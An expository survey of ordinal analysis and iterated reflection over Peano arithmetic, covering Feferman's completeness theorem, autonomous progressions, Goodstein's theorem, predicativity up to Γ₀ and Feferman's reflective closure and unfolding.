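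**From a sentence to an ordering.** For the sentence "beyond every number x there is a pair of primes that differ by 2", a counterexample would be a number with no such pair beyond it. We build a tree of attempts to find one. The root has one branch for each x. A program checks x+1, x+2 and so on, adding a node to the branch for each number that does not begin a pair and stopping at the first number that does. The branch for 5 gets nodes for 6 through 10 and stops at 11, because 11 and 13 are both prime.

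The nodes can be arranged in a line so that each node comes after everything that grows out of it, and the branch for a smaller x comes before the branch for a larger one. The root comes last. If there are infinitely many pairs, every branch is finite and the line is a well-ordering of length ω+1. If there is a last pair, the branches for large x never stop, and following one outward moves ever earlier in the line without end. The line is therefore a well-ordering exactly if the sentence is true. Either way, a computer can decide which of two nodes comes first.

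The method works for sentences with more quantifiers. A counterexample to "for every x there is a y such that for every z, R(x, y, z)" consists of a number x and a function that gives, for each y, a z for which R fails. A branch of the tree lists x and then the values of the function one at a time, and it ends as soon as R holds for one of those values. An infinite branch is a complete counterexample. With still more quantifiers, a counterexample needs several functions, which a single function can code.

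PA cannot state that L, the ordering built from φ, is a well-ordering, because this is a claim about every set of L's elements. The proof therefore uses ACA₀, which adds variables for sets of numbers and axioms that guarantee a set for every property an arithmetical formula expresses. ACA₀ proves the same arithmetical sentences as PA, and it also proves that φ holds if and only if L is a well-ordering.

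What PA can state is transfinite induction along L, a schema with an axiom for each formula A:

∀a ((∀b before a) A(b) → A(a)) → ∀a A(a)

In words, if A holds of an element whenever it holds of all earlier elements, then A holds of every element. Pakhomov and colleagues show that ACA₀ with the axiom "L is a well-ordering" proves the same arithmetical sentences as PA with this schema. Any structure in which PA and the schema hold can be expanded by taking as its sets exactly those that arithmetical formulas define. The axioms of ACA₀ then hold, and so does the axiom about L, because a non-empty set of elements without a first member would give a formula for which the schema fails. Every arithmetical sentence that ACA₀ proves with this axiom, including φ, therefore holds in all structures that satisfy PA and the schema, so PA with the schema proves it.

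**From reflection to induction.** The remaining step is to derive the schema from iterated reflection. Say that a theory proves induction up to b if it proves the schema for the part of L before b. Let θ be the statement that, for every ordering L that PA can verify to be linear and every b before a in L, T(a) proves induction up to b. The following argument takes place inside PA.

1. Assume that PA proves θ, and take any b before a.
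2. By this assumption, PA proves that T(b) proves induction up to c for every c before b.
3. T(a) contains uniform reflection for T(b). So for each formula A, T(a) proves in a single sentence that induction up to c holds for every c before b.
4. Suppose that A holds of an element whenever it holds of all earlier ones. By line 3, A holds of everything before c, and therefore of c itself. Since c was any element before b, A holds of everything before b. So T(a) proves induction up to b.

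This derives θ from the assumption that PA proves θ, so PA proves θ by Löb's theorem. Löb's theorem, which also prevents a consistent theory from proving its own soundness, here replaces an induction along L that would be legitimate only if L were known to be a well-ordering.

The last step is to add one new element to the top of L. The theory of the extended ordering contains uniform reflection for the theory at the new element. By the reasoning in lines 2 to 4, it therefore proves induction along the whole of L, and hence φ.

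None of the three steps assumes that φ is true. If φ is false, the construction gives an ordering that is not a well-ordering and a theory that proves φ, as Turing's did. The truth of φ matters only for whether the reflection axioms along the ordering are true.

Pakhomov and colleagues also give a proof that applies Löb's theorem to Schütte's search tree. Löb published in 1955 and Schütte in 1956, so Feferman could have used this proof. Pakhomov and colleagues consider Schütte's result the more important one, because turning a sentence into an ordering by the first method seems to them to give no new insight into why the sentence is true.

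### How far one has to go

Choosing a shorter ordering gives exact bounds. Pakhomov and colleagues adapt a theorem of Chris Ash and Julia Knight that assigns a computable ordering to each Π(2n+1) sentence. The ordering has length ωⁿ if the sentence is true. Otherwise it contains copies of ωⁿ arranged like the rational numbers, and so has an infinite descending sequence. Adding a top element, as before, shows that length ωⁿ+1 is enough for every true Π(2n+1) sentence. For example, a true Π3 sentence needs at most ω+1 steps, and a true Π5 sentence at most ω²+1.

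Length ωⁿ is not enough, even for all the true Π(2n) sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses a similar argument against local reflection. The theorems of V have a Σ2 definition but the true Π2 sentences do not, so V does not prove all of them. For orderings of length at most ωⁿ, the corresponding upper bound is a theory that iterates uniform reflection along a standard ordering of length ωⁿ and adds every true Σ(2n) sentence. The added sentences include all the facts needed to match initial parts of another ordering with parts of the standard one. This theory is sound and its theorems have a Σ(2n) definition, so it does not prove every true Π(2n) sentence. For n = 1, some true Π2 sentence has no proof along any ordering of length ω, although every true Π2 sentence has one at ω+1.

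Kleene's notations give different bounds because less information can be hidden in them. Each finite ordinal has only one notation, while a computable ordering with a single element can be described in a way that nobody recognises as describing a one-element ordering. Every true Π1 sentence therefore has a proof along some one-element ordering, whereas with notations from O one has to go to ω+1, as Turing did. In general, notations for ω^(n+1)+1 are enough for the true Π(2n+1) sentences. Pakhomov and colleagues suspect that this bound is also sharp but leave the question open. They do prove that ω^ω is the sharp bound for arithmetic as a whole. Every arithmetical truth has a proof at some notation below ω^ω, and for each ordinal below ω^ω there is a truth that cannot be proved at any notation for that ordinal. Jens Erik Fenstad had claimed a similar result in 1968, but Steven Savitt found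 a mistake in the proof.

Another open question is how much reflection each step needs. Nobody knows whether reflection for Π(2n+1) formulas alone is enough to prove any true Π(2n+1) sentence within ωⁿ+1 steps, though adding reflection for formulas of every level seems wasteful.

Any such bound undermines Turing's idea of ranking theorems by depth. If one may choose any notation, an easy Π3 truth and a very hard one both have proofs by stage ω²+1, so the ordinal reflects little more than the number of quantifiers. Pakhomov and colleagues therefore call Feferman's theorem a negative result, although the length of a progression does measure strength when one uses only natural notations.

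### Completeness and incompleteness along a path

Feferman's theorem allows a different notation for each sentence. But a person who repeatedly extends one theory must choose one notation at each limit and build on it. A path through O is such a sequence of choices, continued as far as possible. Any two of its members are comparable in the ordering of O, and it has a notation for every ordinal below the Church–Kleene ordinal. Each theory along a path contains the earlier ones, so one can ask what they prove in total.

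Feferman proved that iterating uniform reflection along some paths gives every arithmetical truth. But Feferman and Clifford Spector showed in *Incompleteness along paths in progressions of theories* (1962) that many other paths, including every path with a Π¹₁ definition, fail to give even all the true Π1 sentences. A Π¹₁ definition has the form "for every set of numbers X, …", followed by a condition that quantifies only over numbers. This class is broad enough to include definitions of O itself and of the set of arithmetical truths. According to Walsh's *On the Hierarchy of Natural Theories* (2021), no complete path has a definition of the dual form, "there is a set X such that …", either. Walsh concludes that identifying a complete path is harder than identifying the arithmetical truths.

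Kreisel (1972), in *Which number theoretic problems can be solved in recursive progressions on Π11-paths*, drew a stronger conclusion from the idea of Feferman and Spector's proof. If the theories along a Π¹₁ path settle every instance A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on of some formula, then a computer could have settled them all. In outline, each instance is settled at some stage of the path, and a standard theorem about O implies that these stages all lie below a single notation d on the path. The theory at d therefore settles every instance, and a computer can list the theorems of that theory until the answer appears.

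Let A(n) be "program n never halts". No computer can decide every A(n), so the path leaves some instance undecided. PA can verify any computation that halts, so the program in that instance must run forever, but no theory on the path proves that it does. By Turing's theorem, a theory at stage ω+1, off the path, does prove it. *Consistency of formal systems* (Franzen 2003) attributes the contrast to the choice of notations at limits, since one can iterate uniform reflection through all the constructive ordinals and miss a true Π1 sentence, or prove every truth of arithmetic by using convoluted definitions of the axioms.

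### What completeness means for knowledge

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Feferman's theorem does not guarantee that someone who keeps reflecting on PA can come to know every truth of arithmetic, because recognising a suitable notation for proving a true sentence is at least as hard as recognising that the sentence is true. The encyclopedia makes the same objection to reading Turing's theorem this way.

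Franzén (2004), in *Transfinite Progressions: A Second Look at Completeness*, distinguished the approach of Turing and Feferman, which assigns theories to notations and then selects a path, from later work that fixes a well-behaved ordering at the outset. The later work gives precise comparisons of strength, but Franzén thought the older approach well suited to studying how iterated reflection relates to mathematical knowledge. He called the completeness theorem "a dramatic illustration of the role of intensionality in logic". The choice among descriptions of the same axioms already mattered in Turing's proof, and here it makes enough difference for the progression to prove every arithmetical truth.

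The philosopher Stewart Shapiro had observed that, by Feferman's theorem, anyone able to decide membership in O could determine the truth value of every arithmetical sentence. Franzen (2003), in *Progressions of theories*, replied that this needs no reflection principles, because logicians already knew that every arithmetical question can be converted into a question about whether some number belongs to O. He did not see how the completeness theorems could help in a discussion of what people know or can know in mathematics.

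He did think that progressions themselves are relevant to it. A theory R[a] formalises part of our implicit mathematical knowledge if we know that a is a notation for an ordinal, as we do for the usual notation for ω.

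## Progressions restricted to ordinals already proved well-ordered

The notations in Turing's and Feferman's completeness theorems denote ordinals only if the sentence being proved is true, so using them takes knowledge that the progression itself doesn't supply. In 1960, Kreisel proposed a condition that excludes such knowledge. One may move to the stage at a notation *a* only after proving, at a stage already reached, that *a* denotes an ordinal. Progressions that meet this condition are called autonomous. Strahm (2016), in *Unfolding schematic systems*, describes autonomy as the crucial condition missing from the earlier proposals.

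Turing's notation for Fermat's last theorem shows the effect of this restriction. If the theorem had a counterexample, Turing's program would output the would-be successor of its own limit d, and d would come before itself. PA proves this conditional, so any stage that proves that d is a notation already proves Fermat's last theorem. One may then move on to the next stage, but doing so adds nothing new about the theorem.

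The language of PA cannot express that an ordering is a well-ordering. The usual solution is to add a predicate symbol X to the language, with no axioms about X except that induction applies to formulas containing it. If the extended theory proves transfinite induction along an ordering for X, the proof works whatever set X stands for, so the ordering is a well-ordering. Transfinite induction for only the formulas of arithmetic would not guarantee this, since some computable orderings have infinite descending sequences but no arithmetically definable ones.

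In an autonomous progression, the starting theory proves that certain orderings are well-ordered, which permits reflection along them. The extended theories then prove that longer orderings are well-ordered, which permits more reflection, and so on. How far the progression goes depends on how much longer the orderings become in each round.

### Transfinite induction in PA

PA can code the ordinals below ε₀ as numbers because each is a finite sum of powers of ω whose exponents have the same form. Transfinite induction up to α applies to progressive formulas, those that hold of an ordinal whenever they hold of all smaller ones. Gerhard Gentzen showed how to derive induction up to ω^α from induction up to α. Given a formula A, let A⁺(x) be the formula "for every β, if A holds of everything below β, then A holds of everything below β + ω^x".

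1. If A is progressive, so is A⁺. For x = 0, ω^x is 1, and A passes from everything below β to β itself. For x = y+1, ordinary induction carries A past β + ω^y, then β + ω^y·2, and so on. For a limit x, everything below β + ω^x is already below β + ω^y for some y smaller than x.
2. Induction up to α, applied to A⁺, shows that A⁺ holds of everything below α. Since A⁺ is progressive, it also holds of α.
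3. Taking β to be 0, A holds of everything below ω^α.

Ordinary induction is induction up to ω. From it, PA proves induction up to ω^ω, then up to ω^(ω^ω), and so up to every ordinal below ε₀. This method cannot reach ε₀ itself. A⁺ has more quantifiers than A, so each new level of the tower needs induction for a more complicated formula, and a single proof can use only finitely many induction axioms. No other method can prove induction up to ε₀ in PA either, because Gentzen showed that this induction proves Con(PA), which PA cannot prove if it is consistent.

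### One step of uniform reflection

Even ordinary induction follows from uniform reflection over a weaker theory. Elementary arithmetic (EA) has exponentiation but allows induction only for formulas with bounded quantifiers. For any formula A and any number n, we can prove by logic alone, in n steps, that if A holds of 0 and passes from each number to the next, then A holds of n. EA proves that there is such a proof for every n, so EA with uniform reflection for EA proves the induction axiom for A. This is half of the result that EA + RFN(EA) has the same theorems as PA. Logicians usually attribute the result to Kreisel and Lévy, according to Frittaion's *A note on fragments of uniform reflection in second order arithmetic* (2022).

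Kreisel and Lévy also showed that the next step, PA + RFN(PA), has the same theorems as PA with transfinite induction up to ε₀. The proof that reflection implies this induction repeats the argument for EA. Gentzen's proofs follow a uniform method, so PA proves that for every k, PA proves induction up to a tower of k ω's. Reflection then yields induction up to all of these towers in a single statement. Every ordinal below ε₀ lies below one of them, so this gives induction up to ε₀.

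For the other direction, Frittaion outlines an argument that uses infinite proofs. Suppose that PA proves φ(n). Replacing the induction axioms with the ω-rule turns the proof into an infinite tree of height less than ω+ω. This tree may still contain statements much more complicated than φ(n). Gentzen's method of cut elimination removes them, which makes the tree taller but keeps its height below ε₀. Only parts of φ(n) and their instances then remain, so every line is covered by a definition of truth for formulas of limited complexity, which is available in arithmetic. Induction up to ε₀ shows that every line is true, including φ(n).

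The pattern continues above ε₀. An ε-number is an ordinal ε for which ω^ε = ε. The first is ε₀, and the second, ε₁, is the limit of ε₀+1, ω^(ε₀+1) and so on. Uniform reflection for PA with induction up to α gives induction up to the first ε-number after α.

### Goodstein's theorem

Reuben Goodstein's 1944 theorem shows what the first step adds in ordinary number theory. Write a number as a sum of powers of 2, and write the exponents in the same way, so that 35 becomes 2^(2²+1) + 2 + 1. Replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1. Write the result in base 3 in the same way, replace every 3 with a 4, subtract 1, and continue. The theorem is that the sequence reaches zero from any starting number. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83, 109, and it does not reach zero until the base is 3 × 2^402,653,211 − 1.

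The proof replaces the base with ω. The number 4, or 2², becomes ω^ω. Then 26, or 2·3² + 2·3 + 2, becomes ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2, and 41, or 2·4² + 2·4 + 1, becomes ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1. Changing the base leaves the ordinal the same, and subtracting 1 lowers it. Ordinals cannot decrease forever, so the sequence must reach zero. All these ordinals are below ε₀, so induction up to ε₀ is enough to prove the whole theorem. The fact that ordinals cannot decrease forever also limits artificial agents indexed by ordinals.

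Let G(m) be the Σ1 sentence "the sequence starting from m reaches zero". PA proves G(m) for each number m, because PA can verify any calculation that ends, even one as long as the sequence from 4. It also follows from the fact that the ordinal for m lies below some tower of ω's, since PA proves induction up to that tower.

The second way, unlike the first, also shows that PA proves "for every m, PA proves G(m)". The first way assumes that every calculation ends, which is Goodstein's theorem. The second way needs only Gentzen's recipe, and we can describe in PA how to find a tower above the ordinal for any given m. But Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris proved in 1982 that PA does not prove "for every m, G(m)". The missing step is the uniform reflection axiom for G, "for every m, if PA proves G(m), then G(m)". Adding it to PA gives the theorem immediately.

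Repeating local reflection, however often, would not have been enough to prove that every Goodstein sequence terminates. Everything in Turing's local reflection progression follows from PA together with true Π1 sentences, and Freund (2020), in *A mathematical commitment without computational strength*, explains why such sentences add no computational strength. If PA together with a true Π1 sentence ψ proves that a computable function is total, meaning that it has a value for every input, then one can build ψ into the definition of the function to get another definition of the same function, which PA proves total without ψ. But the function that takes m to the length of its Goodstein sequence grows faster than every function that PA proves total.

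Freund also describes a principle of finite combinatorics that local reflection does prove. According to the principle, any collection of finite binary trees that a computer can list has finitely many members such that every tree in the collection contains a copy of one of them. Over PA, the principle is equivalent to local reflection for Σ2 sentences and to a restricted form of induction up to ε₀. It implies Con(PA) but, unlike Goodstein's theorem, does not allow PA to prove that any more computable functions are total.

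### Measuring strength by rounds of reflection

Turing's idea of ranking by depth works for many theories if one fixes a natural ordering in advance. A lemma that *Axiomatizing provable n-provability* (2018) credits essentially to Ulf Schmerl implies that all progressions built along that ordering are provably equivalent.

Schmerl also found how many rounds of reflection for simpler formulas match a given number of rounds for more complicated ones. In Walsh's version, the base theory is EA⁺, which is EA with a function for repeated exponentiation. Over this base, α rounds of uniform reflection for Π(n+1) formulas prove the same Πn sentences as ω^α rounds for Πn formulas. For Π1 formulas, reflection amounts to consistency. One round for Π2 formulas therefore proves the same Π1 sentences as ω rounds of consistency, one round for Π3 formulas the same as ω^ω rounds, and one round for Π4 formulas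 the same as ω^(ω^ω) rounds. PA includes one round for every level, so its Π1 theorems are those provable with fewer than ε₀ rounds of consistency.

Lev Beklemishev turned this into a definition. The Π1 ordinal of a theory is the least upper bound of the ordinals α for which the theory includes α rounds of consistency over EA⁺. It is ε₀ for PA and ε₀·2 for PA + Con(PA). The more common measure, the least upper bound of the ordinals that a theory proves well-ordered, gives ε₀ for both, because adding a true arithmetical axiom does not change it. Walsh thinks Beklemishev's measure achieves what Turing wanted. It is informative only for theories whose Π1 theorems match those of some number of rounds of consistency. Natural theories seem to meet this condition, but some other theories do not.

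Turing's theorem shows that the measure fails when artificial orderings are allowed, and transfinite induction is just as easy to manipulate. Kreisel showed that one can prove the consistency of any reasonable theory by induction along a suitable ordering of length ω. One such ordering puts the numbers in their usual order unless some k codes a proof of a contradiction in the theory, in which case it reverses the order of the numbers from k onwards. If the theory is consistent, this is the usual ordering, but induction along it proves that there is no such k. Beklemishev showed that, on the other hand, any computable ordinal, however large, has an ordering along which induction does not prove the theory's consistency.

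Nobody has a precise definition of a natural ordering that would exclude such cases. Beklemishev has proposed deriving the notations from the reflection principles, by building terms from consistency statements of increasing strength and ordering them roughly by what they imply. Walsh thinks the results so far are too coarse to single out this system as the right one.

The autonomy condition doesn't solve this problem either. Franzen pointed out that, for any α below ε₀, there is an autonomous notation for ω+1 whose theory proves that PA with α rounds of consistency statements added is consistent. For an infinite α, one such notation can be built from a program that outputs the usual notations for 0, 1, 2 and so on while it searches for a contradiction in the theory with α rounds. If it found one on input n, it would switch to the standard notations for α+n, α+n+1 and so on.

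PA proves that the program's limit is a notation whether or not the program finds a contradiction, because PA proves induction well beyond α. There is no contradiction to find, so the limit is ω. But PA also proves that if there were a contradiction, the theory at the limit would contain it. The consistency statement at stage ω+1 therefore implies that the theory with α rounds is consistent. So ω+1 steps achieve what would otherwise take a much longer progression, without requiring anyone to know in advance anything that PA does not prove. For Franzen this matters little to the theory of knowledge, where the point is only that our implicit mathematical knowledge includes the theorems at autonomous notations.

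### Three stopping points

When the notations are natural, an autonomous progression stops at the first ordinal that none of its stages proves well-ordered. Kreisel hoped that such limits would give exact boundaries to informal kinds of reasoning. *On the methodology of informal rigour* (Dean and Kurokawa, 2021) lists finitist proof and predicative definability among the candidates for Kreisel's method of making informal ideas precise.

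Hilbert wanted to justify the rest of mathematics by finitist reasoning, in which a finitist treats numbers as concrete objects and makes general claims only when each instance can be checked. Kreisel set up an autonomous progression for this reasoning and found that its limit was ε₀, which is also the proof-theoretic ordinal of PA. On this analysis, a finitist can justify induction along each ordinal below ε₀ but not along ε₀ itself.

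A later system by Feferman and Strahm illustrates the loop with a rule that permits induction along an ordering after a proof that the ordering has no infinite descending sequence. Such induction justifies new definitions of functions by nested recursion. William Tait showed that nested recursion along ω·α can be used to prove that ω^α has no infinite descending sequence. Starting from ω·2, one gets ω², then ω^ω, then ω^(ω^ω), and the limit is ε₀. Without the rule, the system is only as strong as primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA), a much weaker theory that Tait took to be the whole of finitist reasoning. In this setting, the difference between Tait's view and Kreisel's is whether a finitist may use the rule.

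**Uniform reflection over PA stops at the first α for which ε_α = α.** Here ε_α is the ε-number at position α, counting from ε₀. Each round of uniform reflection extends provable induction to the next ε-number, so α rounds prove induction along every ordinal below ε_α. Pakhomov and Walsh (2021), in *Reducing ω-model reflection to iterated syntactic reflection*, state the corresponding result for ACA₀, the version of PA with variables for sets. PA proves induction along each ordinal below ε₀, so the progression can begin with any number of rounds below ε₀. Together these rounds prove induction along every ordinal below ε_{ε₀}. Using those ordinals as lengths raises the bound to ε_{ε_{ε₀}}, and so on.

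The limit is the first ε-number that equals its own index. The loop never reaches it, because if α is below the limit, so is ε_α. Halbach, who tentatively credits Feferman with the result, shows that the autonomous progression proves the same arithmetical sentences as a theory that allows any finite number of levels of truth predicates. Strahm finds the same ordinal for the analogous theory with levels of sets.

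**Predicative mathematics stops at Γ₀.** A definition of a set is predicative if it does not refer to a totality that includes the set. Henri Poincaré, Russell and Hermann Weyl all advocated this restriction at some time. A predicativist who accepts the natural numbers can form sets in levels. The first level contains the sets defined by arithmetical formulas, and each later level contains the sets defined by quantifying over sets of lower levels. Under Kreisel's condition, level α may be used only after a proof at an earlier level that α is well-ordered, and this determines how many levels are available.

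These levels grow much faster than rounds of uniform reflection over PA, because each one supplies new sets, and later proofs can use induction for formulas about them. Oswald Veblen's family of functions on ordinals describes this growth. The first function, φ₀, takes β to ω^β. Next, φ₁ lists the fixed points of φ₀, which are the ε-numbers, and φ₂ lists the fixed points of φ₁. Uniform reflection over PA stopped at the first fixed point of φ₁. Each later function lists the common fixed points of all the earlier ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory at stage ω^α proves well-orderings up to φ_α(0).

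Using each result as the next index gives 1, then φ₁(0) = ε₀, then the first value of the function with index ε₀, and so on. The limit is Γ₀, the first ordinal α for which φ_α(0) = α. In the mid-1960s, Feferman and Schütte independently proved that the predicative progression reaches every ordinal below Γ₀ but not Γ₀ itself. Weaver's *Predicativity beyond Γ₀* describes Feferman's version as saying that no finite chain of notations leads from 0 to Γ₀ if the theory at each notation has to prove that the next is a notation. Γ₀ is still a countable ordinal with a computable well-ordering, and ordinary set theory easily proves that it exists.

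### From well-ordering to soundness

Autonomy models a reasoner who justifies each step before taking it. At any point, such a reasoner has used only finitely many stages, each justified from an earlier one. But this assumes that proving an ordering is well-ordered is enough to justify accepting the theory reached by iterating reflection along it.

The natural argument for this assumption is itself a transfinite induction. If all the theories before b are sound, then the theory at b is sound, because it adds only true reflection axioms. So if a is well-ordered, the theory at a is sound. This argument applies induction to the property "the theory at b is sound". But the earlier stage proved induction only for sets, or for formulas in its own language, and that language cannot express soundness for all sentences. Someone who takes a well-ordering to support induction for every meaningful property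 will accept this step, but it is less clearly legitimate for a predicativist, who accepts only the sets constructed so far.

The reasoner also has to accept each step separately without accepting the general statement that, for every notation a, everything the theory at a proves is true. With the general statement as an axiom, one can prove that Γ₀ is well-ordered. Weaver argues that anyone entitled to accept all the separate steps is also entitled to accept the general statement.

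## Reflective closure: extending a theory with a truth predicate

An autonomous progression relies on ordinals throughout. Strahm mentions the objection that the idea of a well-ordering is not obviously part of our conception of the natural numbers. If so, a person could accept all of arithmetic and still lack an idea that the progression requires. In *Reflecting on incompleteness*, Feferman (1991) wrote that he had hoped for some years to give a "more realistic and perspicuous finite generation procedure". He wanted axioms and rules that do not mention ordinals but still yield whatever someone who accepts a given theory ought to accept. He called the result the theory's reflective closure.

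His procedure uses a truth predicate, which is needed anyway to express global reflection, the most direct statement of soundness. With the right axioms for truth, global reflection for PA becomes a theorem and need not be added as an axiom.

### Compositional truth

The simplest such theory is CT(PA), short for compositional truth over PA. It adds a predicate T, and Tφ means that the sentence φ is true. (Like □φ, Tφ contains φ's code number and not φ itself.) The axioms follow Tarski's account of how the truth of a sentence depends on its parts:

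- An equation without variables, such as 2 + 2 = 4, is true exactly if its two sides have the same value.
- ¬φ is true exactly if φ is not true.
- φ ∧ ψ is true exactly if φ and ψ are both true.
- ∀x φ(x) is true exactly if φ(n) is true for every number n.

These axioms cover only arithmetical sentences, which do not contain T. CT(PA) also extends PA's induction schema to formulas that contain T.

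By the last axiom, ∀x (x + 0 = x) is true exactly if n + 0 = n is true for every n, and by the first axiom this means that n + 0 has the value n for every n. In the same way CT(PA) proves Tφ ↔ φ for each arithmetical sentence φ. A list of these equivalences would not be enough to prove that PA is sound, since a proof could use only finitely many of them. But each compositional axiom covers infinitely many sentences at once, and with their help CT(PA) proves global reflection for PA:

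1. The axioms of PA other than induction are true, by their equivalences.
2. Take any formula A(x). Suppose that A(0) is true, and that A(n+1) is true whenever A(n) is. Then the property "A(n) is true" holds of 0 and passes from each number to the next, so by induction it holds of every number. The induction axiom for A is therefore true. Since A was any formula, this covers all of PA's induction axioms.
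3. The axioms of logic are true, and the rules of logic lead from truths to truths. For example, if φ → ψ and φ are true, so is ψ.
4. Now use induction on the length of proofs. Suppose that every proof of at most n lines ends in a truth. The last line of a proof with n+1 lines is either an axiom or follows by a rule from earlier lines, each of which has a proof of at most n lines. In both cases it is true.
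5. So everything PA proves is true.

If a line has free variables, "true" here means true whatever numerals replace them.

Most of CT(PA)'s added strength comes from induction for formulas containing T. *Reflecting and unfolding* (Cantini 2023) cites results showing that if induction is allowed only for formulas without T, the theory proves no new sentences of arithmetic, even with an added axiom stating that all of PA's induction axioms are true. That axiom replaces step 2, but nothing replaces step 4. So someone who moves from PA to CT(PA) accepts a new word and also accepts that induction holds for the property it expresses.

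The argument also depends on PA's axioms. Step 2 can handle infinitely many axioms because they all have the same form. Halbach points out that compositional truth may not be enough to prove that all of a theory's axioms are true if they do not come from finitely many schemas.

Stating the soundness of CT(PA) requires a second truth predicate, which applies to sentences containing the first predicate, T. Stating the soundness of the resulting theory requires a third, and so on through the transfinite. According to Halbach, an autonomous progression of such theories continues through every level below Γ0, far beyond the finite levels that match uniform reflection. But the truth predicates are indexed by ordinals, so even the language of these theories depends on a notation system, a dependence Feferman wanted to avoid.

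### Truth for sentences about truth

The alternative is a single predicate that applies to sentences containing it. We cannot both extend the axioms of CT(PA) to all such sentences and add that Tφ is true exactly if φ is true. Let λ be a liar sentence ¬Tλ, which means that λ itself is not true. By the axiom for negation, λ is true exactly if Tλ is not true. By the added axiom, Tλ is true exactly if λ is true. So λ is true exactly if it is not true. Dropping the added axiom blocks this argument, although repeated reflection on such a theory can still lead to a contradiction.

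In 1975 Saul Kripke described a truth predicate that leaves some sentences without a truth value. At first only sentences of arithmetic have values. Then sentences such as "'0=0' is true" get theirs, then sentences about those, and so on through the ordinals until nothing changes. Kripke called a sentence grounded if it gets a value this way. The liar sentence never gets one, because its value would depend on itself.

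Feferman's axioms for such a predicate, now called KF (Kripke–Feferman), treat truth and falsity separately. A sentence is false if its negation is true.

- An equation is true exactly if its two sides have the same value, and false exactly if they do not.
- ¬φ is true exactly if φ is false, and false exactly if φ is true.
- φ ∧ ψ is true exactly if both parts are true, and false exactly if at least one is false.
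- ∀x φ(x) is true exactly if every φ(n) is true, and false exactly if some φ(n) is false.
- Tφ is true exactly if φ is true, and false exactly if φ is false.

KF has no axiom stating that every sentence is true or false, so the liar argument shows only that λ is true exactly if it is false. This leaves λ either both or neither. Many logicians add an axiom that no sentence is both true and false. With this axiom, KF proves that λ is not true. Since λ is equivalent to the claim that λ is not true, KF also proves λ. Proving both λ and that λ is not true is awkward for a theory of what one ought to accept.

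### The ordinary reflective closure

The ordinary reflective closure of PA, Ref(PA), is KF with induction for all formulas, including those that contain T. Its axioms do not mention ordinals, but one can recover the levels of truth inside it. A sentence is determinate if it is true or false but not both. Ref(PA) proves Tφ ↔ φ for determinate sentences, and it proves that all sentences of arithmetic are determinate. The formula "x codes a sentence of arithmetic, and that sentence is true" is also determinate for every number x, because the first half is false if x does not code such a sentence, which makes the whole false, and the second half is determinate if x does. All sentences built from this restricted truth predicate are therefore determinate, and they form the next level.

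If the sentences at all levels below α are determinate, so are those at level α. To conclude that the sentences at all levels up to some ordinal are determinate, one needs transfinite induction for a formula that contains T. Gentzen's method works for such formulas as it does in PA, so Ref(PA) reaches every level below ε₀.

Feferman compared the result with ramified analysis, which formalizes the predicativist's levels of sets. "Analysis" here means a theory of sets of natural numbers, which can code real numbers. Each set variable has an ordinal as its level, and RA<α is the system with all the levels below α.

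A number n belongs to the set that φ(x) defines exactly if φ(n) is true, so we can restate claims about all arithmetically definable sets as claims about the truth of arithmetical formulas. The next level of sets corresponds to the next level of truth. Feferman proved that Ref(PA) has the same strength as RA<ε₀. Cantini notes that if we restrict induction to formulas without T, KF proves no more arithmetical theorems than PA, although some of the proofs are much shorter in KF.

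The orderings that Ref(PA) proves well-ordered are those below φ_{ε₀}(0), which follows ε₀ in the sequence that leads up to Γ0.

### The substitution rule and the full closure

To get further, Feferman changed how PA states induction. PA has an induction axiom for each formula of its own language. But someone who accepts induction would presumably also accept it for any property she later came to understand, whatever language expresses it. Feferman's schematic version of PA, PA(P), has a predicate symbol P and the single axiom

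P(0) ∧ ∀x (P(x) → P(x+1)) → ∀x P(x)

If φ(P) is a theorem that contains P but not T, the substitution rule allows one to infer φ(ψ) for any formula ψ, including formulas that contain T. The full reflective closure, Ref*(PA(P)), consists of PA(P), the KF axioms, an axiom that the sentence P(n) is true if and only if P holds of n, and the substitution rule.

The rule produces the same kind of loop as an autonomous progression:

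1. Suppose the closure proves transfinite induction up to α for P.
2. By substitution, it proves transfinite induction up to α for every formula, including those with T.
3. By the argument for Ref(PA), it has truth for all levels up to α. The lowest level now includes sentences about P.
4. Truth at these levels replaces the sets at the corresponding levels of ramified analysis, and the proof used there gives transfinite induction for P up to φ_α(0).

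Without the substitution rule, the loop runs only once, starting from the ordinals below ε₀, so the proof-theoretic ordinal of Ref(PA) is φ_{ε₀}(0). With the rule, the loop can start again, and Ref*(PA(P)) has the strength of RA<Γ0. A finite set of axioms and rules that makes no reference to ordinals is therefore as strong as the predicative progression.

Feferman called this a closure because he objected to adding a second truth predicate for the whole language. Adding one would require treating T like a predicate of arithmetic, so that every sentence Tφ would be either true or false in the new sense. Feferman thought this would "vitiate the informal idea" of partial truth (quoted by Weaver). His objection does not apply to adding the statement that Ref*(PA(P)) is consistent, an arithmetical sentence that Ref*(PA(P)) cannot prove.

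Feferman later conceded that this use of truth had "an air of artificiality". Strahm explains that the axioms for truth may be less evident than the axioms of PA, in which case they are not clearly implicit in PA. *Iterated reflection principles over full disquotational truth* (2017) partly answers this objection. It starts from simple rules for passing between φ and Tφ in a non-classical logic, and shows that two rounds of reflection yield axioms for Kripke's truth predicate. Someone who accepted the simple rules would therefore not need to assume the compositional axioms separately. But the resulting axioms are those of a non-classical theory that proves much less arithmetic than KF.

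### Unfolding

Feferman himself responded by dropping the truth predicate. In 1996 he proposed the "unfolding" of a schematic theory, an idea he developed with Strahm. The question is now which operations and predicates, and which principles about them, someone who has accepted the theory ought to accept.

Their main example starts from non-finitist arithmetic (NFA), which has less than PA. It has zero, successor and predecessor, two axioms about them, and schematic induction for P, but no addition or multiplication. The first stage of the unfolding adds operations, which can be thought of as programs that may take other operations as inputs and may fail to give an output. One of them is addition, which computes x + 0 as x and x + (y+1) as the successor of x + y. To prove that it always gives an output, one substitutes "x + y is a number" for P(y) in the induction axiom. Multiplication works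 the same way, so this stage has exactly the strength of PA.

The second stage adds predicates as objects. It starts with the natural numbers, equality and P, and forms new predicates by negation, conjunction and "for every number". This gives RA<ω, which has only the finite levels of sets. The last stage adds an operation called join, which combines an infinite sequence of predicates into one. One can then collect all the finite levels in a single predicate and continue from there. According to Strahm, each use of the substitution rule in the loop leads from α to ε_α without join and to φ_α(0) with it. The full unfolding, like the full reflective closure, has the strength of RA<Γ0.

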